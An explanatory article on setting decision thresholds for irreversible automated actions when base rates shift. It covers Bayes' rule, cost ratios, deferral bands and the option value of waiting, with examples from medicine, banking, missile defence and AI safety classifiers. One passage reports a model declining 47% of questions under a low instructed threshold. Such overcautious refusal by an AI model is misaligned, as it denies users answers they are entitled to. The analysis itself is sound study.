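# Setting decision thresholds for irreversible actions when base rates shift during operation

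## What a measured error rate says, and what it leaves out

Many automated systems sort cases into two kinds and act on one kind. Bank screening software blocks a payment when the payee appears to be a party under sanctions. An air-defence system fires at a missile it classifies as hostile, and a monitor attached to an AI agent stops a command that looks harmful. Typically the system gives each case a score and acts when the score passes a fixed value, called the decision threshold. Some of these actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can practically undo their effects after discovering a mistake.

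Developers normally test such a system on cases whose correct classification they already know, and an authority approves it based on the error rates. Those rates measure how often the system makes mistakes on each kind of case. Anyone who has to answer for an action also needs to know how likely it is that the system picked the right case when it acted. That depends partly on how common the right cases are where the system operates, which the error rates don't measure.

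### The four outcomes

A target is a case of the kind the system exists to detect, such as an infection, a sanctioned party, a hostile missile or a harmful command. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of targets among all the cases the system meets. Suppose a system meets 100,000 cases at a base rate of 1%:

| | Targets | Non-targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 990 | 990 | 1,980 |
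| System clears | 10 | 98,010 | 98,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The system flags 990 of the 1,000 targets, which is a sensitivity of 99%, and lets 10 through, a miss rate of 1%. It leaves 98,010 of the 99,000 non-targets alone, a specificity of 99%, and wrongly flags the other 990, a false-positive rate of 1%. All four figures come from reading down a column. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are targets, comes from reading across the top row: 990 out of 1,980, or 50%. So a system that is right about 99% of targets and 99% of non-targets is right half the time when it acts. (Machine-learning papers usually write "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for PPV.)

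Developers choose how many targets and non-targets to include in a test, but nobody controls those numbers in service. Changing the mix from a thousand of each to ten times as many of one as of the other should leave sensitivity and specificity about the same, but it will change the positive predictive value (PPV).

### From error rates to the share of correct actions

Write π for the base rate, S for the sensitivity and F for the false-positive rate. Targets make up a share π of all cases, and the system flags a fraction S of them, so flagged targets are πS of the total. Non-targets make up 1 − π, and the system flags a fraction F of those, which adds (1 − π)F. The PPV is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

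PPV = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' theorem, the general rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easier to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Dividing flagged targets by flagged non-targets gives

πS / ((1 − π)F) = π / (1 − π) × S / F

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the base rate expressed as odds. The likelihood ratio, S/F, is how many times more probable a flag is for a target than for a non-target. Physicians know the same rule as post-test odds and pre-test odds, the wording in *Bayes at the Bedside*. Its attraction here is that it keeps two things apart: the test results supply the likelihood ratio, and the place where the system operates supplies the prior odds.

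With 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity the likelihood ratio is 99. At a base rate of 10% the prior odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 99 gives 11 to 1. At 1% the odds go from 1 to 99 up to even. At 0.1% they start at 1 to 999 and end near 1 to 10. Per 100,000 cases:

| Base rate | Targets flagged | Non-targets flagged | PPV | Targets among cleared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 92% | 0.11% |
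| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% | 0.010% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% | 0.001% |

The number of wrong actions barely changes, but the number of right ones falls sharply, reducing the total number of flags from 10,800 to 1,098. An operator who watches only the total would see it drop by about 90% and might well take this as good news.

The odds form also shows that the PPV is one half when the prior odds equal F/S. For a sensitive test and rare targets, this happens when the base rate is close to the false-positive rate. Below that point, most positives are false, and well below it, the PPV falls almost in proportion to the base rate.

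In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) worked through the extreme case of software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He assumed a small site that writes a million log records a day, about twenty of them traces of an attack, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that never missed an attack would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Sensitivity matters far less. Cutting it from 100% to 70% at the lower false-positive rate reduces the share of real alarms only from two thirds to 58%. Axelsson's inputs were rough guesses, but it follows from Bayes' theorem that the false-positive rate matters much more than sensitivity for any target this rare.

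The mathematics here is simple, but people still get it wrong. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight diagnostic problems that stated the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity and asked for the PPV. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of participants answered wrongly. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that combined correctness with confidence. The survey was small and used percentages, which people find harder than plain counts. However, most test reports also present error rates as percentages to the people who approve systems.

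The formula is hard to check against real data because false positives usually sit unrecognised among the flagged cases. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a setting where they could identify them. Their detector scans the price of S&P 500 futures, contracts on a US share index, for the sudden moves that accompany official economic announcements, and official records show which detections were real. They ran the same detector over three sets of dates. On the Federal Reserve's meeting days, all of which had an announcement, every detection was real. On the first Friday of each month, the base rate was 82% and 91% of detections were real. On business days 6 to 16 of each month, the base rate was 10.5% and only 18.3% of detections were real. The formula gave 17.7% for this last set, whereas averaging the results from the first two sets would have given 95.5%.

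Huang and colleagues used each set's own sensitivity in the formula. By their counts, it was 90% on the meeting days and about 66% on the last set, so sensitivity changed along with the base rate. The base rate still accounted for most of the change in the result, since the formula gives about 23% even with sensitivity held at 90%. The meeting days could not have exposed the problem because they contained no non-targets. The detector could not produce a false positive there, even though its false-positive rate was about 36%.

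### Why the usual test scores do not warn of this

Test reports often begin with the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Habibzadeh explains in *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (2025) that the AUC is the probability that a randomly selected person with the disease has a higher test result than a randomly selected person without it. Because this definition draws one case from each group, the AUC is the same whether targets are one case in ten or one in a million. It measures how well the system ranks cases but doesn't show how many of the cases above a given threshold are real targets.

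*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) illustrates the gap with a hypothetical defence against callers who use deepfakes to impersonate someone. The defence stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of honest calls. As the base rate of attacks falls from 1% to 0.1% and then 0.01%, its precision falls from 47.6% to 8.3% to 0.9%, while its AUC stays the same. To restore precision to roughly 47% at a base rate of 0.1%, the defence would have to cut its interference with honest calls tenfold. This follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which a tenfold drop in the prior odds needs a tenfold rise in the likelihood ratio to offset it.

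Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, depends on the base rate of the test set. It equals πS + (1 − π)(1 − F), an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the base rate. Precision also depends on the base rate. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports tests of classifiers that block harmful prompts to AI models, using 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 73.6% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 4.8% of the harmless ones. Its precision was 99.3%, and the paper remarks that "almost nothing that is blocked is harmless". That is true in this test, where about nine in ten prompts are harmful, but at a base rate of 1% the same two rates give a precision of about 13%.

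Accuracy would meanwhile go up, from 76% on the test to 95%, because harmless prompts now dominate and the classifier handles those better. A program that never blocked anything would score 99%. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, accordingly warn that comparing accuracy across samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful. (In the 99%/99% example accuracy stays at 99% throughout, but only because sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal.)

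Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend plotting precision, rather than the false-positive rate, against sensitivity when targets are rare, because readers tend to take a high specificity as a sign that flags are reliable. In their small example, sensitivity and specificity both stay at 0.6, but precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33 because targets go from half of the cases to a quarter. The recommendation is sound, but the plot shows precision at the test set's base rate, so it predicts performance in service only if the base rate there is the same. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) separately argues that using the area under this curve to choose between models introduces biases, because the area changes with prevalence.

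It seems better to measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate, then calculate precision for the base rates the system might encounter in operation. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial filter for harmful text, does this for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It also calculates precision from the pessimistic end of each confidence interval. This matters most when a test finds no false positives, because the measured rate would then give a precision of 100% at every base rate. If a system wrongly flags none of 100 harmless cases, the 95% interval that *SITO* uses still allows a false-positive rate of 3.7%. With that rate and a base rate of 1%, even a system with perfect sensitivity would have a precision of only 21%.

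### The cases the system clears

So far the base rate has been falling. When it rises, the PPV improves and the danger moves to the cases on which the system does nothing. The share of cleared cases that are in fact targets is

π(1 − S) / (π(1 − S) + (1 − π)(1 − F))

and it grows with π. For the 99%/99% test it is about 1 in 100,000 at a base rate of 0.1% and about 1 in 900 at 10%, a hundredfold increase with no change in the test. Axelsson looked at the same formula for his network and saw no cause for concern, which was reasonable with 2 targets per 100,000 records. With commoner targets and a weaker test the effect is plain. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* takes a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity: at a prevalence of 5%, 99% of negative results are correct, and at 50% only 89% are.

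The balance between false alarms and misses also shifts with prevalence. *Beyond accuracy* describes a test whose false alarms and misses are roughly equal in number at a prevalence of 20%. At 30%, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, misses outnumber false alarms. For some systems, a shift towards misses is the more serious one, because clearing a case can be as final as acting on it, as when a missile defence battery holds its fire and loses the chance to intercept.

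### A threshold that outlives its base rate

Base rates change for reasons outside the system, as when an epidemic recedes or a government adds names to a list. They can also change because the system works. *On the Formalism of The Screening Paradox* (2020) describes this effect in medicine. Doctors treat the people who test positive, the disease becomes rarer, and the PPV of the same test falls in later rounds. In the table of 100,000 cases, removing half of the 1,000 targets lowers the PPV from 50% to 33%.

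*Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) linked the choice of cut-off on a psychological test to prior probability. The problem is harder when the prior probability changes after the cut-off is in use. Suppose a threshold fixes S and F, and an authority approved it at a base rate π₀ because the PPV there was high enough to justify acting (how high that must be depends on how bad each kind of error is). During operation the base rate moves to π₁. Suppose also that S and F stay the same, which is the favourable case. The AUC then stays the same too, and the system keeps acting at the old threshold while nobody yet knows π₁. For which values of π₁ does the approval still hold, how many irreversible actions will the system take before anyone can tell that the base rate has left that range, and what should it do with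 the cases that arrive in the meantime?

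## How costs and base rates fix the threshold

The approval at the end of the last section depended on someone judging the PPV high enough to justify acting. In decision theory, that level follows from the costs of the two possible errors. C_FA is the cost of a wrongful action, meaning one against a non-target, and C_M is the cost of a missed target. Both costs must be in the same unit, which can be money, years of life or anything else.

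### The rule of least expected cost

Take a single case and let p be its posterior probability, the chance that it is a target given both the evidence and the base rate. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_FA. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pC_M. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)C_FA < pC_M, and collecting the terms in p gives

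p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) gives the same short proof for the decision to treat a patient. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two error costs. If the two errors are equally bad, the system should act on anything more likely than not to be a target. If a wrongful action is nine times as bad as a miss, the system should act only when the probability of a target reaches 90%.

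Correct decisions can also have costs, since a patient whose disease is found and treated may still die of it. C_FA is then the extra cost of acting on a non-target compared with leaving it alone, and C_M is the extra cost of leaving a target alone compared with acting on it. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example with costs of 5 for an unneeded intervention, 0 for leaving a healthy person alone, 95 for an undetected disease and 15 for a treated one. C_FA is therefore 5 and C_M is 80, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) applies the formula to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes. The threshold there falls from 38% to 22% as the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%.

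Researchers in three fields reached this rule in different ways. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived a version of it in 1954 for signal detection theory, the study of how to tell electronic signals from noise, as Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) recount in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*. In 1975 the physicians Pauker and Kassirer proposed a treatment threshold for medicine, based on the benefit of treating the sick and the harm of treating the healthy. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the rule for machine learning and pointed out that it can be right to act as if a case belongs to the less probable class. His example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. When an action is irreversible, acting wrongly often does more harm than failing to act, so the system should leave alone many cases that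 are probably targets.

### Why the score cut-off moves and the probability threshold does not

The base rate appears nowhere in the formula for the threshold. It affects the decision through p, because posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Substituting that into the rule gives a condition on the evidence alone:

likelihood ratio > (C_FA / C_M) × (1 − π) / π

The likelihood ratio here is how many times more likely a target is than a non-target to receive the case's exact score, whereas the ratio S/F in the previous section averaged over every score above the cut-off. It is the slope of the ROC curve at the system's operating point. As long as higher scores mean higher likelihood ratios, each value of the right-hand side corresponds to one score cut-off, and the cut-off has to rise when π falls. Philosophers who study how far moral values should influence scientific standards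 of proof face the same constraint. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue that setting such a standard requires base rates as well as values.

Suppose a wrongful action is nine times as costly as a miss. The probability threshold is then 90%, whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, the prior odds against a target are 9 to 1, so the system needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 × 9 = 81. At a base rate of 1%, the prior odds against a target are 99 to 1, so the system needs a likelihood ratio of 9 × 99 = 891.

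If the base rate falls from 10% to 1% and the operator leaves the cut-off at 81, a case that only just passes has posterior odds of 81 to 99, or about a 45% chance of being a target. Acting on it has an expected cost of 0.55 × 9 = 4.95, against 0.45 for holding back. The system also acts on every case with a likelihood ratio between 81 and 891, although none of them has a 90% chance of being a target. The old cut-off would be correct at the new base rate only if a wrongful action cost 0.82 times as much as a miss, so an operator who keeps it is in effect treating wrongful actions as slightly less bad than misses instead of nine times worse.

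A system that outputs probabilities has the same problem. Elkan proves how to revise a probability when only the base rate has changed, which amounts to multiplying the old posterior odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old prior odds. In the example, this divides the odds by 11, so an output of 0.90 from a model built for a 10% base rate now corresponds to a probability of 0.45, and a case needs an output of 0.99 to be 90% likely. The rule "act above 0.90" therefore stops being a probability threshold once the base rate changes and becomes only a cut-off on a score.

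The required adjustments are large in realistic cases. The National Academies, in *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, work through a cancer test where a miss loses half a year of life and a false positive loses a twentieth of a year. When prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, the required likelihood ratio rises from 0.90 to 9.9. The best operating point on their ROC curve moves from 80% sensitivity and a 17% false-positive rate to 42% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) fits curves to an antibody test and finds that, with equal costs, going from balanced groups to a 10% prevalence raises the best cut-off from about 191 antibody units to 526. The expected cost is 39% lower at that cut-off than at the popular one, which maximises sensitivity plus specificity and so ignores prevalence.

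In practice, people often don't adjust the cut-off when costs or base rates change. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose manufacturers chose cut-offs for screening donated blood. The cut-offs stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, although a false positive then meant a frightened patient rather than a discarded pint of blood. They also stayed the same across populations with between 30 and 45,000 infections per 100,000 people. With constant costs, the required likelihood ratio falls from about 3,000 to nearly 1 over that range.

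In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested how changes in prevalence affect classifiers on 30 medical imaging tasks. They developed the classifiers on balanced test data and then varied the class ratio up to ten to one. Cut-offs tuned on the development data did not carry over to the new ratios. Adjusting the probabilities to the new prevalence reduced expected cost by 25% on average compared with no recalibration, though some of that reduction probably comes from correcting networks that were already badly calibrated. Of 53 papers that used the same data sets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

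### What the correction costs

Moving the cut-off doesn't restore the performance the system had before. Suppose the scores of non-targets are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of targets have the same distribution but with mean 3. This detector is good, with an AUC of 0.98. The likelihood ratio at score x is exp(3x − 4.5), so a ratio of 81 corresponds to a score of 2.97 and a ratio of 891 to a score of 3.76. Raising the cut-off from 2.97 to 3.76 cuts sensitivity from 51% to 22%.

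At the new base rate of 1%, with a miss costing 1 and a wrongful action 9, the results per 100,000 cases are:

| | Targets acted on | Wrongful actions | Targets missed | Total cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off stays at 2.97 | 514 | 150 | 486 | 1,840 |
| Cut-off moves to 3.76 | 222 | 8 | 778 | 850 |
| System switched off | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The system does more harm at the old cut-off than switching it off would. Correcting the cut-off makes the system barely worth running, but it then misses more than three quarters of the targets, so an operator who monitored only sensitivity would think the correction had broken it.

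Compared with switching the system off, each correct action saves C_M and each wrongful action adds C_FA, so the system is better than nothing only while its PPV exceeds C_FA / (C_FA + C_M). This is the probability threshold again, applied to the average flagged case. With the old cut-off, the PPV at a 1% base rate is 77%, well short of the required 90%, which it reaches at a base rate of about 2.6%. This gives one limit on how far the base rate can fall before the approval lapses. With this detector and these costs, an unadjusted system is worse than no system below about 2.6%, though it stops being the best available option well before the base rate falls that far.

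### Deferral as a third choice

So far the system has had to act or hold back, but it could also pass the case to a human reviewer or a further test. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a classifier that may decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that when both kinds of error cost 1 and declining costs c, the classifier should decline whenever p lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it decides only when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

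Unequal costs shift the two edges separately. Suppose a reviewer who never errs costs r per case. Deferring is cheaper than holding back when r < pC_M, and cheaper than acting when r < (1 − p)C_FA. So the system should defer when

r / C_M < p < 1 − r / C_FA

With costs of 9 and 1 and a review cost of 0.1, the review band runs from 10% to 98.9%. Most cases on which the two-choice system would have acted alone now go to the reviewer. In the normal example at a 1% base rate, about 1,760 cases per 100,000 fall in the band, and the total cost drops from 850 to about 420. If the review cost r exceeds 0.9, there is no band and the 90% threshold applies again.

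The edges of the band are probabilities, so the scores that correspond to them also have to change when the base rate does. In this example, the correct band contains 13% of cases at a base rate of 10% and under 2% at a base rate of 1%. An operator who keeps the old scores after the base rate falls from 10% to 1% sends the reviewer about 7% of cases, four times as many as necessary, and lets the system act alone on some cases that are only 89% likely to be targets.

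Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer misses a fraction m of targets and wrongly approves action against a fraction f of non-targets, deferring costs r + pmC_M + (1 − p)fC_FA. Setting this equal to the cost of each alternative gives a narrower band:

(r + fC_FA) / ((1 − m)C_M + fC_FA) < p < ((1 − f)C_FA − r) / ((1 − f)C_FA + mC_M)

With m and f both at 5%, the upper edge falls only slightly, from 98.9% to 98.3%, but the lower edge rises from 10% to 39%. Below 39%, the added risk of a wrongful action outweighs the benefit of review, so the system should hold back without sending the case to the reviewer. When wrongful actions are the more harmful error, sending doubtful cases to a fallible reviewer can therefore make outcomes worse.

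This calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally good on all cases. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model should defer to a second model when the second's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of deferring. Deferring whenever the first model is unsure gives the same result if the second model's error rate is the same on all cases. It can fail if the second is a specialist, because the first may then forward cases that the second handles even worse. Reviewers' time is also limited, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that minimises cost while keeping the share of deferred cases below a set limit.

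Medicine uses a similar band. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) tell doctors to withhold treatment below one probability of disease, treat without testing above a higher one, and test in between. A further test is useful only if its result could change the decision. Another National Academies text gives the example of an exercise test that leaves the probability of heart disease at 98% if abnormal and 76% if normal. Many physicians would consider that difference too small to justify the test. They would be right if they would treat at 76%, but if their threshold for treatment is 90%, the result determines whether they treat.

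### Three premises

**Somebody can state the costs.** Only their ratio is needed, and Swets and colleagues suggest estimating it directly when the individual costs are too hard to agree on. If an authority has already approved a cut-off at a known base rate, the implied ratio is the likelihood ratio at that cut-off multiplied by the prior odds. But the ratio may differ from case to case. In Elkan's card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent one and earns 2% by approving a legitimate one. By the formula, it should refuse a $1,000 payment once fraud is about 4% likely, but a $10 payment only at about 40%. *PRISM* (2026), a method for deciding when an AI assistant should offer unrequested help, likewise scales the cost of staying silent by the probability that the user needs the help.

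Elkan also warns against measuring costs from inconsistent starting points. A well-known data set on German bank loans assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to the other two outcomes. But a refused loan leaves the bank in the same position whoever applied, so the two refusals should have the same cost. The mistake doesn't affect the threshold, which depends only on cost differences between actions for the same kind of customer. It does distort comparisons of total cost between periods with different shares of good customers, such as those an operator makes after a base-rate shift. For irreversible actions, the cost of a miss is even harder to determine, because a system that holds back can sometimes act later.

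**The probabilities are calibrated.** Of the cases given a probability of 90%, nine in ten are targets. Flores and colleagues point out that a single threshold requires calibration only at that threshold, but an uncertain base rate widens the requirement to a range. In the example, the range covers old outputs from 0.90 to 0.99, where evidence is scarce. Only about 8 in 100,000 non-targets score above the corrected cut-off, so a test with 10,000 non-targets would on average contain fewer than one such case. The test that justified the original cut-off will rarely be big enough to justify the corrected one. Errors in the probabilities also make deferral worse, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that separate thresholds for each class then do better than Chow's rule.

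Retraining can also disturb calibration. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tests language models that predict the results of actions. After further training on pairwise comparisons, keeping the original model's cut-off of 0.23 would have raised wrongful rejections from 1.7% to about 13%. Choosing a new cut-off for the retrained model removed the increase.

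Language models asked for both a probability and a decision can break the rule in a more basic way, by letting the costs influence the probability. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) had four AI code reviewers judge 720 proposed software changes, half of which had failed their tests. When the prompt made accepting a bad change ten times as costly as rejecting a good one, the stated probabilities moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, though the evidence was the same. (For one of the four, this could have been ordinary variation between runs.) All four reviewers' decisions led to greater losses than rejecting every change would have. Kudum and colleagues then applied the ten-to-one rule in code to probabilities that the same reviewers had given under equal costs. Losses fell from between 1.4 and 3.7 per issue to between 1.0 and 1.13, compared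 with 1 for rejecting everything. Separating the two steps therefore removed most of the excess loss, but the reviewers still weren't accurate enough to justify approving many changes, and the coded rule accepted at most 2.25% of them.

Stating a threshold in the prompt is no more dependable. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that several leading models almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty for errors made declining the best policy most of the time. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, failed in the opposite way, declining 47% of questions under an instructed threshold of only 10%. It seems safer to ask the model for a probability and use ordinary code to compare it with the threshold.

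The rule assumes that cases are independent. It minimises cost one case at a time, which minimises the total only if the costs add up and one decision doesn't affect the next. For example, a missile battery that fires at a doubtful target has one interceptor fewer for the next. A single faulty data feed can give a thousand non-targets the same high score within an hour, and a thousand simultaneous wrongful actions may be much more than a thousand times as bad as one. The formula still works in such cases if C_FA includes the knock-on costs, but C_FA then changes from hour to hour.

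### Fixing an error rate or a PPV instead

Many organisations fix a performance figure instead of stating costs. Analyse-it's *Decision threshold*, the documentation of a statistics package, notes that developers of simple screening tests often choose the cut-off that gives a fixed true-positive or false-positive rate. For more complex cases it gives a cost formula that omits the base rate, so the resulting cut-off minimises cost only when half of all cases are targets. Other organisations require a minimum PPV, such as the World Health Organization's 99% target for HIV diagnosis.

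The table compares the policies using the same normal distributions. Each pair of figures is for base rates of 10% and 1%, in that order, and assumes the operator follows the policy exactly. The last column gives the total cost per 100,000 cases at the 1% base rate.

| Policy | Score cut-off | Sensitivity | PPV | Probability at the cut-off | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 0.15% | 2.97, 2.97 | 51%, 51% | 97%, 77% | 90%, 45% | 1,840 |
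| PPV of at least 90% | 2.36, 3.35 | 74%, 36% | 90%, 90% | 60%, 72% | 1,000 |
| Least expected cost | 2.97, 3.76 | 51%, 22% | 97%, 96% | 90%, 90% | 850 |

A fixed false-positive rate requires no estimate of the base rate, and it gives every innocent person the same small risk of a wrongful action however many targets there are. Swets and colleagues accept this approach where people can name a rate above which errors are intolerable. However, it does not protect against a falling base rate, because the cut-off never moves.

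A minimum PPV responds to the base rate, and the public can understand a rule that nine in ten actions must be correct. But a PPV of 90% is a much weaker requirement than a probability threshold of 90%. PPV is an average over all flagged cases, so near-certain cases can offset weak ones. At the 10% base rate, this policy acts on cases that are only 60% likely to be targets. At a 1% base rate, its cost equals that of switching the system off, because a PPV of 90% is the break-even point for nine-to-one costs. An organisation that catches as many targets as this minimum allows therefore gains no net benefit from the system.

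Acting on a fixed number of the highest-scoring cases, known as top-K selection, is worse than either. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reviewed papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that most evaluations used top-K measures or a fixed threshold. Top-K selection suits an office that can inspect only so many files a day, but it can be disastrous for irreversible actions. At a 10% base rate, the least-cost cut-off flags 5,276 cases per 100,000. If the base rate falls to 1%, only 1,000 of every 100,000 cases are targets, so keeping the same quota would produce at least 4,276 wrongful actions, even with a perfect ranking.

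If an authority can't agree on costs, it can still set the lowest probability at which the system may act on any single case. A minimum of 90% implies the same nine-to-one ratio, but people may find it easier to debate how sure they want to be than how many missed targets are as bad as one wrongful action.

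## What irreversibility adds to the calculation

The threshold in the last section comes from comparing acting with holding back, using only the evidence available at the time. Leaving out what the operator might learn later does little harm when the operator can reverse a mistaken action. But taking an irreversible action also gives up the chance to use later information, such as news that the base rate has fallen.

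### Degrees of irreversibility

Whether a mistake is irreversible is a separate question from how expensive, harmful or hard to detect it is, though people easily confuse them. An airline that grounds its whole fleet over a false alarm loses a fortune, but the aircraft can fly the next day. A bank that freezes the wrong family's account can do severe harm within a week, but it can still lift the freeze in a minute. An email sent with a spelling mistake can't be recalled, but the mistake hardly matters. A wrongly deleted record can be hard to detect, but it is easy to restore from a backup if someone notices the loss before the backup expires.

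Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can get the time back. It is more useful to ask how much of the earlier situation somebody can restore, for how long, and with how much effort or expense. One click restores a deleted file until somebody empties the bin. A bank can cancel a payment it is still holding, but it may need the recipient's cooperation to recover the money after the payment settles. After a missile launch, operators have at most a few seconds to abort.

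Researchers in automated planning call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state, though *POLAR* (2026) describes how later work made reversibility a matter of degree. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can change course mid-task, counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensating would be too burdensome. Compensating for an action is different from restoring the initial state. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification, which offsets the message without unsending it.

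*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. This scale is separate from the severity of the harm and from the agent's confidence. An action is restorable only if somebody has recorded the earlier state, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited it too. Restoring the saved copy erased the second edit every time. An undo command can therefore cause harm once other people have built on the changed state.

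Labels of this kind are open to dispute. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with AI help and left 75 unchanged. Sixty-seven of the actions seemed harder to undo than their labels indicated.

### Why waiting has a value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land before anyone knows what it would be worth intact. Claude Henry published a similar analysis in the same year, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the corresponding theory of business investment in a 1994 book. The argument they share has five premises:

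1. The value of the action is uncertain when the decision comes up.
2. The decision-maker could also take the action later.
3. Taking it now rules out refusing it later, whereas holding off leaves both choices open.
4. Information about its value will arrive in the meantime.
5. Some of the news that might arrive would change the decision.

Somebody who must decide now gets the larger of two averages, the expected value of acting or the expected value of refraining. Somebody who waits can pick whichever turns out better in each situation, and so gets the average of the larger values. Writing E for an expected value,

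E[max(act, refrain)] ≥ max(E[act], E[refrain])

The left side is strictly greater whenever the fifth premise holds. Economists call the difference the quasi-option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) proves the inequality without assuming risk aversion.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates the effect of irreversibility with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average, so the company would build under the usual rule. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. But if the factory cost less than $642, the company should build at once, because the sales lost by waiting would be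 worth more than the information gained.

### A case just above the threshold

The same reasoning applies to an uncertain base rate. Suppose a correct action gains 1, a wrong one loses 9 and doing nothing scores 0, so that the system should act above 90%. A case arrives that is 95% likely to be a target at the old base rate. There is a 10% chance that the odds of meeting a target have fallen tenfold since then. That would cut this case's odds from 19 to 1 down to 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 66%. (The 10% already allows for anything the case itself reveals about the base rate.)

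At 95%, acting is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50. At 66%, it is worth about −2.45.

| | Base rate unchanged (90% likely) | Odds fallen tenfold (10% likely) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.50 | −2.45 | 0.21 |
| Wait, then act only if unchanged | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45, less the cost of delay |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over both possibilities, the case is 92% likely to be a target. Under the static rule, the operator would therefore act, and acting is better than never acting. But if the operator can find out the base rate first, waiting is better still as long as the loss from delay is less than about 0.24, which is the chance of a shift multiplied by the expected loss from acting after one.

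Delay can use up money or staff time, or let the target get away. If the only risk is losing the opportunity, waiting is the better choice here unless the chance of losing it is more than 54%. If delay instead adds a fixed loss of 0.1, waiting is best for every case that was between about 91% and 97.6% likely to be a target at the old base rate. Above that range, the expected loss after a shift is too small to justify the delay.

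Waiting has value only because the system might learn that the base rate has fallen. Learning that it has risen would change nothing, because the system would act on this case anyway. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, finds the same pattern in a model of pollution policy, where the value of waiting depends only on outcomes in which society would regret having acted.

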